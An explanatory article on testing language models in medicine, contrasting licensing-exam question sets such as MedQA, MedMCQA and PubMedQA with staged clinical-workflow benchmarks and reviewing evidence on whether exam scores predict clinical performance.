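# Testing language models in medicine: licensing-exam questions and clinical-workflow benchmarks

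## Two ways of testing a language model on medicine

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to text from a user. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Patients and doctors ask these models medical questions, and researchers want to know how far to trust the replies. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a reference answer for each, so that they can compare different models' scores.

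Medical benchmarks for language models fall into two broad kinds. An exam benchmark consists of questions, usually multiple choice, written for medical licensing exams or in their style. A workflow benchmark takes a model through two or more linked stages of a patient's care. Exam benchmarks came first and still account for most of the well-known scores. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* and describe a shift from testing knowledge to assessing practice. They write that models now routinely beat humans on licensing exams, but that how this performance carries over to clinical work is still poorly understood.

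### Exams, records and the emergency visit

Medical graduates must pass a licensing exam before they can practice independently. In the United States, this is the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam as a check of the baseline knowledge a person needs before being free to treat patients. A typical question opens with a vignette, a one-paragraph written case edited to contain the information needed to answer. The vignette gives the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and a few test results, and is followed by a one-line question and the answer options.

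Hospitals instead keep each patient's notes, test results, orders and codes in an electronic health record (EHR). Many people write in it, at different times and for different purposes, and much of what they write is irrelevant to the decision at hand.

Information enters this record in a rough order during an emergency visit. At triage, a nurse notes the complaint, measures pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing, and scores the patient's acuity, meaning how urgently she needs care. A doctor then takes a history, examines her and forms a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain her state, ranked by likelihood. The doctor orders tests, whose results arrive over minutes or hours. Treatment often starts before anyone is sure of the cause. The disposition follows, which is the decision about where the patient goes next, such as home or a hospital ward. The final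 diagnosis enters the record last. A stage in a workflow benchmark is one of these decision points, together with the information available at that moment.

### The same patient as a question and as a visit

Take an invented patient with abdominal pain. As a five-option exam question, her case might read like this:

> A 71-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with severe abdominal pain that began suddenly 3 hours ago. She has atrial fibrillation and stopped taking her anticoagulant 2 weeks ago. Her pulse is 104/min and irregular. The abdomen is soft, with only mild tenderness. Serum lactate is 4.2 mmol/L. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Acute pancreatitis. (B) Acute mesenteric ischaemia. (C) Diverticulitis. (D) Perforated peptic ulcer. (E) Small-bowel obstruction.

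The answer is B, a clot that has travelled from the heart and blocked an artery that feeds the bowel. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form, and an anticoagulant is a drug that prevents them. Pain far worse than the examination suggests is the textbook sign of a bowel short of blood. The model has to connect these clues and return one letter, which a short script compares with the answer key.

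The same woman as a staged visit makes a longer test.

| Stage | What the model is given | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Exam question, for comparison | The finished vignette and five options | One letter |
| Triage | Age, sex, "abdominal pain, vomited once", vital signs | An acuity level, for instance from 1 (most urgent) to 5 |
| History and examination | The triage entry, old notes, a medication list that still includes the anticoagulant | Questions for the patient, examinations to perform, a ranked differential diagnosis |
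| Tests | Her replies and the examination findings | Orders for blood tests and scans |
| Treatment | Results of the tests it ordered, and no others | A revised differential, drugs and doses, calls to specialists |
| Disposition | Everything so far, and her response to treatment | Home, ward, intensive care or operating theatre |
| Final diagnosis | The whole course of the visit | A diagnosis in free text or as a code |

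The disease is the same, but the model can now fail in more places, and an early failure can spoil later steps. The vignette states that she stopped her anticoagulant. In the visit, the record is wrong about this, and the model can find out only by asking her. It sees a lactate result, which may indicate that tissue is short of oxygen, only if it orders the test. It also has to order the right scan. A CT angiogram, timed to show the arteries, would reveal the clot, whereas an ordinary abdominal CT can miss it. A model that would have picked B at once from the list might send this woman to a ward with suspected gastroenteritis. It might also do well, but the exam question doesn't test whether it would have asked about the anticoagulant.

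Workflow benchmarks seldom cover every stage of clinical work. Many cover only two or three, and some provide the patient's history without requiring the model to ask for it. They also need a reference answer for each stage they test, whereas an exam question needs only a single letter.

### MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA

Three public question sets appear often in reports on medical models. The most used is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. It has 12,723 questions in English for the US exam, 34,251 in simplified Chinese for mainland China's and 14,123 in traditional Chinese for Taiwan's. Later suites often use only the US part, which has 1,273 test questions. US questions average about 117 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a sample of 100, 98 described a patient, while most of the Chinese and Taiwanese questions asked for a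 single fact. The team deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four, and cited the fair-use rules of copyright law as the reason.

MedQA began as an open-book test. It came with 18 English medical textbooks, and a program had to find the relevant passages before choosing an answer. The best system in 2020 answered 36.7% of the US questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Models today usually take the test without the textbooks.

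Sources disagree about where the US questions came from. Alaa and colleagues write that MedQA consists of licensed USMLE questions, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still gives licensing exams as the origin. *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine* (Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues, 2025) says that 300 questions came from the exam company's own tutorial material and the rest from commercial websites, with no information on who wrote them or how they were checked.

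The original MedQA paper mostly supports the second account. Its main text loosely describes the questions as collected from the national board exams, and then as coming from "both real exams and mock tests". According to the appendix, the team scraped the US questions from Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, three websites that sell or offer study material to medical students. Only the Taiwanese questions came from an official examination site, which may be what "real exams" refers to. The 300 tutorial questions do not appear in the 2020 paper, so that detail must come from another source. "USMLE-style practice questions" is therefore the accurate description of the US part. A model's score on it measures performance on study material that nobody has shown to be as hard as the exam or as carefully checked.

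MedMCQA is larger, and its questions are much shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, collected 193,155 four-option questions across 21 subjects. The questions average about 13 tokens, too short for a detailed patient case. The set is based on Indian exams that select medical graduates for postgraduate training, not on licensing exams. Most of the questions, the 182,822 used for training, come from mock tests and online practice series. Pal and colleagues kept the questions from two entrance exams for development (4,183) and testing (6,150). They split the set by exam because exam papers tend to repeat similar questions from year to year, and a random split would have put near-copies of test questions in the training data. Their best model scored 47%, against about 90% for the top human candidates. Alwakeel and colleagues doubt that anyone can confirm the exam questions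 are genuine.

PubMedQA often appears beside these two, although its questions don't come from an exam. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built it from research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce a heart-rhythm disorder afterwards. The model reads the article's abstract with the conclusion removed and answers yes, no or maybe. Two annotators with medical training labelled 1,000 of these questions, one with the conclusion in view and one without, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Half of the 1,000 form the test set. The dataset also includes 61,200 unlabelled items and 211,300 generated by a simple rule that turns statement titles into questions. One annotator working without the conclusion reached 78% accuracy and the best model of the time reached 68.1%, while always answering yes would score 55.2%.

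Humans labelled only 0.4% of PubMedQA. Alwakeel and colleagues object to this, but it matters less than it seems because the machine-labelled items are used for training and don't count towards the test score. A stronger objection is that PubMedQA tests whether a model can read the results of one study, and patients appear only as part of the study data.

### How exam questions became the standard

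Much of the appeal of exam questions is convenience. PubMedQA's first author, Qiao Jin, points out on a personal blog that with a fixed list of options, anyone can compute accuracy in seconds without paying a clinician. Free-text answers are harder to score because the older automatic measures compare wording and often disagree with human judgement, and human graders are slow. The exam sets were also free to download, and they suited the practice, which medical research adopted from machine learning, of competing for the top place on a shared leaderboard.

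Exam questions also came with a pass mark, which lets a company or a newspaper say that a model has "passed" the test that doctors pass. A score on a homemade data set could not convey this. The comparison with doctors is only approximate, however. Qiao Jin takes 60% on MedQA as the passing line, but MedQA is not the USMLE, and its creators deliberately left out a human score because examinees' results range from nearly full marks to failure.

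By the mid-2020s, most of the influential papers on medical language models tested them on exam questions. Alaa and colleagues looked at the 100 most cited papers from the preceding five years and found that 60% used public benchmarks built from medical exams. The other 40% used public or private hospital data. MedQA was the most frequently used dataset.

Real patient data is less common in the wider literature. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) reports that only 5% of evaluations used real health-record data, based on a count that ended in February 2024. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and much larger count, covering 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published up to September 2025. Language models helped sort the studies: 1,704 were exam-style, 1,857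 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 (about 23%) used real patient data. Only 19 of the 1,048 were prospective randomised trials. Some of the rise from 5% to 23% is probably a real change in practice, and some may come from a broader definition of patient data. Neither count contradicts the 40% among highly cited papers, which are a small and unusual group.

Meanwhile the leading exam benchmark stopped separating the best models from one another. The last results on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that tests models, date from 16 April 2026:

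| Model | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| o1 | 96.52% |
| GPT 5.1 | 96.38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.37% |
| GPT 5 | 96.32% |
| GPT 3.5, for comparison | 58.47% |

Vals AI has since archived its MedQA benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. The top nine models score within half a percentage point of each other. Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random for its baseline, which gives a score near 96% a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so the order among the nine means very little. o1, a model from 2024, ranks first, ahead of several that came out a year or more later. The MedHELM paper cites an even higher score, about 99%, from earlier work. Exam sets contain errors in their answer keys, which may explain some of the remaining gap to 100%. Scores may also be high partly because MedQA has been public since 2020 and, as Vals AI notes, developers could have trained their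 models on it.

Automatic scoring can underrate a model that gives its answers in the wrong format, which probably happened to Command R+, at the bottom of the same leaderboard. It scored 2.65%, far below the 25% that guessing would earn, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the result. The model sometimes left out the letter of its chosen option, although Vals AI wrote a script to catch other ways of answering and checked the remaining replies by hand.

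### What a score is supposed to measure

A score of 96% shows how a model did on a particular set of questions. It supports the claim that the model has a doctor's medical knowledge, which nobody can observe directly, only to the extent that the test measures that knowledge. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl on psychological tests.

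Alaa and colleagues use the example of the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. Depression can't be measured directly, as temperature can with a thermometer, so the questionnaire asks about symptoms. A version that asked almost entirely about sleep and appetite might still predict who will later be diagnosed with depression, but it would be a poor measure of depression because it would neglect low mood and the loss of pleasure. A 1982 check of the real questionnaire found that it covered six of the nine diagnostic criteria then in use well, covered two in part, and missed agitation altogether.

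The same reasoning applies to a licensing exam. For human candidates it is a proxy for clinical ability, which its designers have refined over decades by watching how people perform on it. Someone who can answer the abdominal-pain question has usually also spent years on wards, learning to ask about tablets and to distrust an old medication list. The exam can leave those skills out because people who have the knowledge tend to have the skills too. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume the same of a language model, which may have acquired the knowledge from text alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's exam scores predict its clinical performance.

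Qiao Jin defends a more modest use of exam questions. He argues that a model that cannot reach 60% on MedQA should not go forward to any clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the exam cannot practise. A high score would only qualify a model for further tests. That seems right, but the screen now excludes few models, since 86 of the 95 on the Vals AI list reach 60%. Jin suggests writing harder question sets for the same quick, cheap screening.

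Workflow benchmarks have this problem too, even though they use data from real patients. Alaa and colleagues point out that tests built on hospital data involve design choices that need the same scrutiny. If a benchmark scores triage against the acuity level a nurse entered, it measures agreement with that nurse. On a busy night, the nurse's rating may differ from how urgently the woman with abdominal pain needed care.

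## What exam questions and edited case notes leave out

Someone who writes an exam question about a woman with abdominal pain does part of the doctor's work in advance. The writer picks the facts that matter, includes ones a doctor would still have had to ask about, lists the possible diagnoses, ensures that exactly one is correct, and leaves out what happened before and after. A model can then answer correctly without the skills needed to make those choices.

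### Five edits between the patient and the question

An exam vignette about a woman with a blocked artery might contain about ten facts, nearly all of them pointing towards that diagnosis. Her hospital record might also contain gallstones on an old scan, a knee replacement, a blood-pressure drug and a page of normal findings, and a doctor would have to work out what to ignore. Alaa and colleagues counted the medical concepts in MedQA vignettes and in notes from a large academic hospital. They used cTAKES, a program that picks out medical terms, and matched the terms to a standard catalogue of medical vocabulary. The hospital notes contained significantly more concepts. A higher count doesn't by itself make a note harder to use, since a routine list of normal findings adds many concepts but little difficulty.

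A better test is to change the text and see whether the answers get worse. *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added medically irrelevant details to MedQA questions, and clinicians validated the changes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models using 240 clinical cases and six kinds of change to the narrative. All seven did well on the clean cases, which gave no reason to prefer one model to another, but their results diverged sharply when the narratives changed. The quantised models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory, appeared stable because they rarely changed their answers, but this hid a collapse in performance.

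The question writer also supplies facts that someone had to obtain, such as the lapsed anticoagulant and the lactate result, so a model never has to notice that something is missing. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) likewise argues that fixed medical questions rarely test whether a model should have asked for more context or declined to decide.

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a trial in which members of the public consulted language models about medical scenarios, to estimate how much accuracy depends on the way a case is presented. When doctors wrote out the whole case in one message, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. Accuracy was 83% with single messages in the patients' own words and 64% with conversations over several turns. The models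 thus lost about a third of their accuracy before anyone had to act on their advice. Raman and colleagues attribute 12 points of the drop to who wrote the message and 19 to the back-and-forth, but they warn that this split depends on the order in which the conditions are changed and that the figures may not hold elsewhere.

Answer options remove the need to think of the diagnosis. A tired doctor may never consider mesenteric ischaemia, but an exam question can list it as option B. Exam candidates can also reach the answer by eliminating the options that don't fit, which is impossible without a fixed list of diagnoses.

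Exam questions need one defensible answer, so their writers avoid cases on which experts would disagree. Emergency medicine has many such cases. In *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), two emergency physicians independently rated, on a five-point scale, how far each new finding raised or lowered the likelihood of several diagnoses. They gave exactly the same score only 52.6% of the time. They agreed better on the final ranking of the diagnoses, with a correlation of 0.77. Doctors have to act despite this uncertainty, often by treating for one condition while testing for another.

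Models do much worse when they must name all the plausible diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study from the hospital group Mass General Brigham in which 21 models worked through 29 standardised cases in sequence, and medical students scored the replies against a reference manual. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* reports that every model failed on more than 80% of the differential-diagnosis questions. The scoring was harsh, because any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure, including a list with one omission. But the cases were tidy, so messy records can't explain the result.

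Turning a case into an exam question separates it from the decisions around it, so a wrong answer doesn't affect what happens to the patient next. In a hospital, if a triage nurse underrates a patient's pain, the patient stays in the waiting room, and the doctor who eventually sees her starts from that low rating. Clinicians have to remember their earlier decisions, notice when new results contradict them, and change course, which are skills a single question doesn't test.

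### Sparse, unstructured and sequentially dependent

Unlike the information in a vignette, real clinical information is sparse, unstructured and sequentially dependent. These properties are easy to confuse, but a benchmark can have any one of them without the others.

Information is sparse when it lacks facts needed for the decision. At triage, the nurse has the woman's age, complaint and vital signs, and must assign an acuity level. The anticoagulant is not on the form, even if the form is neat and every box is filled in, so the nurse has to ask further questions or decide without that information.

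Information is unstructured when it sits in free text instead of fixed fields. ER-Reason contains 25,174 notes, about seven per emergency patient, ranging from imaging reports to discharge summaries. Suppose the allergy field in the woman's record is blank, but a radiology report from three years ago mentions a rash after an injection of contrast dye. This matters because a CT angiogram uses the same dye. The record contains the fact, but someone has to find the sentence and see its relevance. Different professions also write different things down. According to Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues object that exam-based tests rest on physicians' knowledge and poorly represent what nurses and other staff contribute.

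Decisions are sequentially dependent when an earlier one changes the information available for a later one. For example, a doctor who orders an ordinary abdominal CT may have to make the next decision from a report that doesn't mention a clot, whereas an angiogram would have nearly settled the diagnosis. Presenting a case in instalments doesn't by itself create this dependence. If the third instalment includes the angiogram result whatever the model ordered in the second, a bad order doesn't affect the information the model has for its next decision.

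### Notes written after the diagnosis

Researchers who want something closer to practice than exam questions often turn to discharge summaries and published case reports. A discharge summary is a doctor's account of a hospital stay, written when the patient leaves, and a case report is a journal article about one patient. Both describe real people, but their writers already know the diagnosis, and this hindsight affects what they include.

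An invented pair of notes on the same woman shows the effect. A doctor types this 40 minutes after she arrives:

> 71F, abdo pain since this evening, vomited x1. Shellfish at lunch, husband has loose stools too. AF, hypertension, gallstones on scan 2019, knee replacement. Meds as per list. Says pain is terrible. Abdo soft, mildly tender. ?gastroenteritis ?gallstones. Bloods sent, fluids, review later.

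Nine days later, a colleague writes the discharge summary. A researcher deletes the diagnosis and everything after it, and uses the rest as a test case:

> A 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, off anticoagulation for two weeks, presented with sudden severe abdominal pain out of proportion to examination findings. Her lactate was raised at 4.2 mmol/L. She had CT angiography.

The second note no longer states the diagnosis, but every remaining sentence points to it. The shellfish, the husband and the gallstones are gone because they turned out not to matter, and the missed anticoagulant is now in the first line. "Terrible" pain in a soft abdomen has become "pain out of proportion to examination", the textbook phrase for a bowel with too little blood supply, which a doctor is more likely to use after the scan has shown the clot. The name of the scan is also a clue, since doctors don't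 usually order a CT angiogram for gastroenteritis. A model that diagnoses the second note correctly may do no better than the first doctor if given the first note.

Case reports introduce further selection because journals prefer unusual patients and instructive stories. *DiagTrace* (2026) is a benchmark of 225 cases from published reports, and its limitations section describes such reports as selective summaries that may not reflect routine care. The steps in DiagTrace follow the order of the article, and human checkers found places where this differed from the order of events. The benchmark also gives the model the final diagnosis at the start. Its score therefore measures how well a model can reconstruct the steps leading to a known answer, and the paper cautions against reading it as a measure of diagnostic ability.

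Whether a note gives a model the benefit of hindsight depends on which decision the test is about. A discharge summary from a patient's previous admission is fair to include in a test about the current emergency visit, because the emergency doctor could have read it too. ER-Reason includes notes from each patient's previous hospital encounter as background. The discharge summary from the current stay gives the answer away. Researchers could measure how much it does so by comparing a model's accuracy with the arrival note to its accuracy with that summary, using the same patients and removing the diagnosis from both documents.

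### What the answer options contribute

Answer options are the easiest of the five edits to study, because researchers can change them and leave the rest of the question alone. Alaa and colleagues varied the number of options in MedQA and found that every model's accuracy fell as the number rose. Some of this fall is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *n* options on the others. Its expected accuracy is

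*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

If *k* is 0.6, the model scores 80% with two options, 70% with four and 64% with ten, although its knowledge hasn't changed.

Outside medicine, extra options sometimes make no detectable difference. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) compared 5 and 11 options on school mathematics problems and found no significant change for GPT-4o or the Llama models, though some other models did worse with 11. This fits the formula, by which a model that can solve nine problems in ten should lose only about one point, too little to detect in a small test. A model can also calculate the answer before looking for it among the options, so wrong numbers don't distract it much. Clinical questions less often allow this, because several diagnoses may fit the same findings to different degrees.

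Removing the answer options altogether has a much larger effect. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of practice cases. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with four options and 50.9% without them. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 24 and 40 percentage points, and the two models trained specially for medicine had the largest drops. Another language model judged whether each free-text answer matched the answer key, and a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled verdicts.

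Losing the chance to guess explains little of this drop. By the formula, a score of 82.3% with four options corresponds to knowing about 76% of the answers, so guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 points. A second experiment casts doubt on the idea that the other 25 points come from models recognising answers they can't produce. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) also removed the options from MedQA and MedMCQA questions, and from a third set. The large models they tested lost far less, and the small models often did better without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal found instead that small models fell further behind large ones without the options.

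Differences in how the questions were prepared probably explain part of the disagreement. Many exam questions make no sense without their options, such as one that asks which of the following is *not* a cause of a disease. Cocchieri and colleagues had a language model rewrite the final sentence of each question to stand alone and discarded the questions it couldn't convert, leaving about 3,000 of 4,183 MedMCQA questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal don't report removing any questions of this kind. The scoring differed too, because Cocchieri and colleagues rechecked answers that matched no option in case they were medically valid. The 31-point drop is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the options help than as a measure of missing knowledge.

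In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions and kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models answered the original and modified versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop in points |
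|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.29% to 92.65% | 48.53% to 61.76% | 26.47 to 36.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 |

The three models in the middle share a row because the paper's text and table assign their drops differently. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops.

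Bedi and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that a model that truly reasons should keep its score because the clinical reasoning behind each question is unchanged. The original question about the abdominal pain requires a candidate to see that mesenteric ischaemia fits best. In the altered version, the candidate must be confident that pancreatitis, diverticulitis, a perforated ulcer and an obstruction are all wrong, without the blood tests or scans that would exclude them. This is harder, and because exam questions usually ask for the "most likely" diagnosis, a candidate may settle for the second most likely. No doctors sat the altered test, so nobody knows how many points a good clinician would lose. With 68 questions, the estimates are also rough, and o3-mini's true drop could plausibly lie anywhere between 11 and 30 points. The experiment does show that these models often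 chose a wrong diagnosis when the right one was missing from the list, and a doctor who starts with the wrong list could make the same mistake.

The effect persists in somewhat newer models and a larger test. Cocchieri and colleagues put each question to 11 models in seven forms, including one with Roman numerals in place of letters, one with the correct option always in position D and one with "None of the provided options" as the right answer. This last form caused the largest drop in models of all sizes. GPT-5-mini averaged 84% over the seven forms but scored only 64% on this one. It answered 58% of the questions correctly in all seven forms. Most of the gap between 84% and 58% comes from the "None of the provided options" form, because a model can't answer more questions correctly in all seven forms than it does in the hardest one. Changing the labels or positions of the options lowered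 the large models' scores much less.

Cocchieri and colleagues also showed three of the models only the options, without the question. The models typically chose the right answer 40 to 50% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. The wording and style of the options may provide clues, since a question writer may phrase the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the options, either by inference or because the questions were in their training data. A model may well know the answers that it can also guess from the options, so these results don't mean that half of its ordinary score comes from guessing.

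### The case for simple questions

Defenders of exam questions can reply that the simplification is deliberate because it makes errors easier to explain. Suppose that a model in a staged visit wrongly sends the woman home. It may lack the knowledge that atrial fibrillation can lead to a blocked bowel artery, or it may have that knowledge but have failed to ask about her tablets, ordered the wrong scan, or missed a line in an old note. The decision alone doesn't show which error occurred. The exam question supplies every relevant fact, so if the same model gets it wrong, most of these explanations are ruled out, leaving a gap in its knowledge, a failure to connect the facts, or an error in the answer key.

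Even critics of exam questions see uses for them. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* calls for tests of whole workflows but still recommends fixed questions for factual recall and for covering many languages and specialties. Cocchieri and colleagues showed that the scores are fragile, but they still regard multiple choice as a practical way to screen models on a large scale. Their own experiments depended on the format, because they could trace a drop in accuracy to one altered option only if everything else in the question stayed fixed. A working hospital record doesn't allow that kind of control.

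Multiple-choice exam questions are easier to defend as a test when a model gets them wrong than when it gets them right. A model can choose the correct option through knowledge, elimination, a lucky guess or a clue in the wording, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Asking the same question with and without its options is a simple way to narrow down the explanation.

Raman and colleagues fault benchmarks for leaving their simplifications unstated. They propose that every benchmark come with a short form, a BenchmarkCard, on which its creators record who wrote the cases, whether each case contains all the information needed, whether the exchange runs over one message or several, whether the model's output counts as the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A hospital can then check each entry against its own setting. For MedQA, the creators would record that each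 case contains all the information needed, and an emergency department seeking help with triage would have to mark that assumption as false.

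## Whether exam scores predict performance on clinical tasks

An artificial test can still predict performance well. A licensing office learns something useful about a driver from an eye chart, even though driving doesn't involve reading rows of letters. So the simplifications in exam questions don't settle whether a model with a higher exam score will also do better clinical work. To find out, researchers have to test the same models on exam questions and clinical tasks and compare the results.

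In psychology, criterion validity is a match between test scores and an outcome outside the test. Alaa and colleagues treat it as one of three sources of evidence for construct validity. The second is content validity, the degree to which the questions cover the whole subject in sensible proportions. The third is whether differences in score reflect differences in the ability itself. For a benchmark, this means that models should rank in roughly the same order on the exam as on clinical tasks that need the same knowledge.

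Gong and colleagues found that leading models scored 84–90% on knowledge benchmarks and 45–69% on practice benchmarks, and they call exam scores "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness". However, the two ranges come from different studies, which used different models and scoring methods. Even with identical models, a drop would show only that the clinical tasks were harder or marked more strictly. Every model could score 30 points lower on clinical tasks and the ranking could stay the same, so a drop alone is not evidence that exam scores fail to predict clinical performance. It does mean that a score of 90% on an exam can't be read as 90% of patients handled correctly.

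### MedQA questions matched to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tested the link directly. They sorted the correct answers to MedQA questions into drugs and diagnoses, translated each into a standard medical code, and searched the records of a large academic hospital for the same code. For each question they took ten progress notes, the entries doctors write as they follow a patient, in which that drug or diagnosis appeared under "Assessment and Plan". They then measured how often each model was right on the questions and on the matched cases. Their measure of prediction was

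α = P(correct on the real case | correct on MedQA)

α is a model's accuracy on the real cases matched to questions it had answered correctly. If exam scores predicted performance on these cases perfectly, α should approach 1. The last column below is not in the paper but follows from the other three.

| Model | MedQA | All matched cases | Cases after a correct MedQA answer (α) | Cases after a wrong MedQA answer (calculated) |
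|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

Alaa and colleagues observe that α is only a little higher than accuracy on all the cases, and conclude that a correct exam answer doesn't strongly predict a correct decision about a similar patient. But this comparison hides much of the effect, because the average over all cases already includes the ones that make up α. For PMY MedLlama, they are three quarters of the total. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on the cases matched to questions the model got wrong. If *m* is the MedQA accuracy and *r* the accuracy on all cases, this is

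(*r* − *m*α)/(1 − *m*)

provided that all the columns cover the same questions. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the cases after a correct exam answer and on only about 9% after a wrong one. Three other models show gaps of 27 points or more. For these models, an answer on MedQA did say something about the matched patients, although some of the gap may arise because common diseases are easier in both settings.

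GPT-4 is the exception, with almost no gap. Alaa and colleagues mention that it often gave no answer on the real notes. If it declined whether or not it knew the answer, its accuracy would fall equally in both columns. Its drop from 0.71 to 0.28, the most striking in the table, therefore doesn't reliably show how many patients it would have misjudged.

Exam scores were much worse at predicting how the models ranked on the real cases. According to the paper's text, GPT-4 led on MedQA and Llama 3 on the real cases, but the table puts PMY MedLlama ahead of GPT-4 on MedQA. Correcting this error doesn't improve the match, since PMY MedLlama ties for fourth on the real cases and Llama 3 is sixth on MedQA. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For these seven models it is about 0, and about 0.1 without GPT-4.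 Seven models are too few to rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

The matching is also loose, because it relies on the correct answer alone. Suppose an exam question asks how to slow the pulse of a patient with atrial fibrillation, and the answer is metoprolol. One of the ten notes matched to it might concern a man who takes metoprolol after a heart attack, a decision that rests on different knowledge. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that shared answers may not be the best measure of similarity, and suggest that clinicians help define a better one. They also sorted questions and notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA has too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

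The models are also old, and repeating the experiment with current ones would be difficult because a model that answers 96% of MedQA correctly leaves only 4% of the questions for the comparison. Its α would almost equal its accuracy on all the cases, regardless of how well the exam predicted performance.

### Correlations across many models

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 168 published studies that each compared at least three models on a medical task, and extracted 702 evaluations of 85 models. For each task, they correlated the models' results with their scores on 15 benchmarks. MedQA had the highest correlation with what Kim and Yoon call real-world clinical performance, at 0.59. Its average correlation with other medical question sets was 0.81.

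The correlation with MedQA scores varied by type of task. It was 0.80 for choosing treatments, 0.70 for both diagnosis and clinical knowledge, 0.52 for answering patients' questions, 0.48 for managing a patient's care overall and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. The treatment figure is based on only five tasks, and the figure for answering patients' questions on only seven.

The term "real-world" overstates how closely the data reflect clinical practice. Two thirds of the evaluations (463 of 702) were themselves multiple choice. Quizzes or board-exam questions were used in 39%, and clinical vignettes in another 39%. The 0.59 correlation is therefore partly between one exam and another. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks taken from board exams, 0.54 with vignettes and 0.36 with the mixed group of other sources.

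The multiple-choice format may matter less than the material. In Kim and Yoon's data, MedQA scores correlated almost as well with human-rated results (0.55) as with multiple-choice results (0.60). *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about hospital notes, with and without answer options. On questions about the content of the notes, every model scored lower without options, but the models' ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.88).

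About 42% of the medical benchmark scores Kim and Yoon used were missing. They filled the gaps with statistical estimates, which were off by about two points on average when checked against known scores. They typically compared only three or four models per task. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the results for single tasks are very noisy. Over half of the evaluations were of GPT models, and the newer models that reason at length came too late to be included.

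The most likely reason MedQA predicts clinical performance is that it reflects a model's general ability. In the paper, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. Both correlations were higher than PubMedQA's, at 0.39. School mathematics has little to do with treating patients, but larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, so almost any demanding test will separate them from small, old ones. An exam that predicts performance for this reason is useful for ruling out weak models but less helpful to a hospital choosing between two strong ones.

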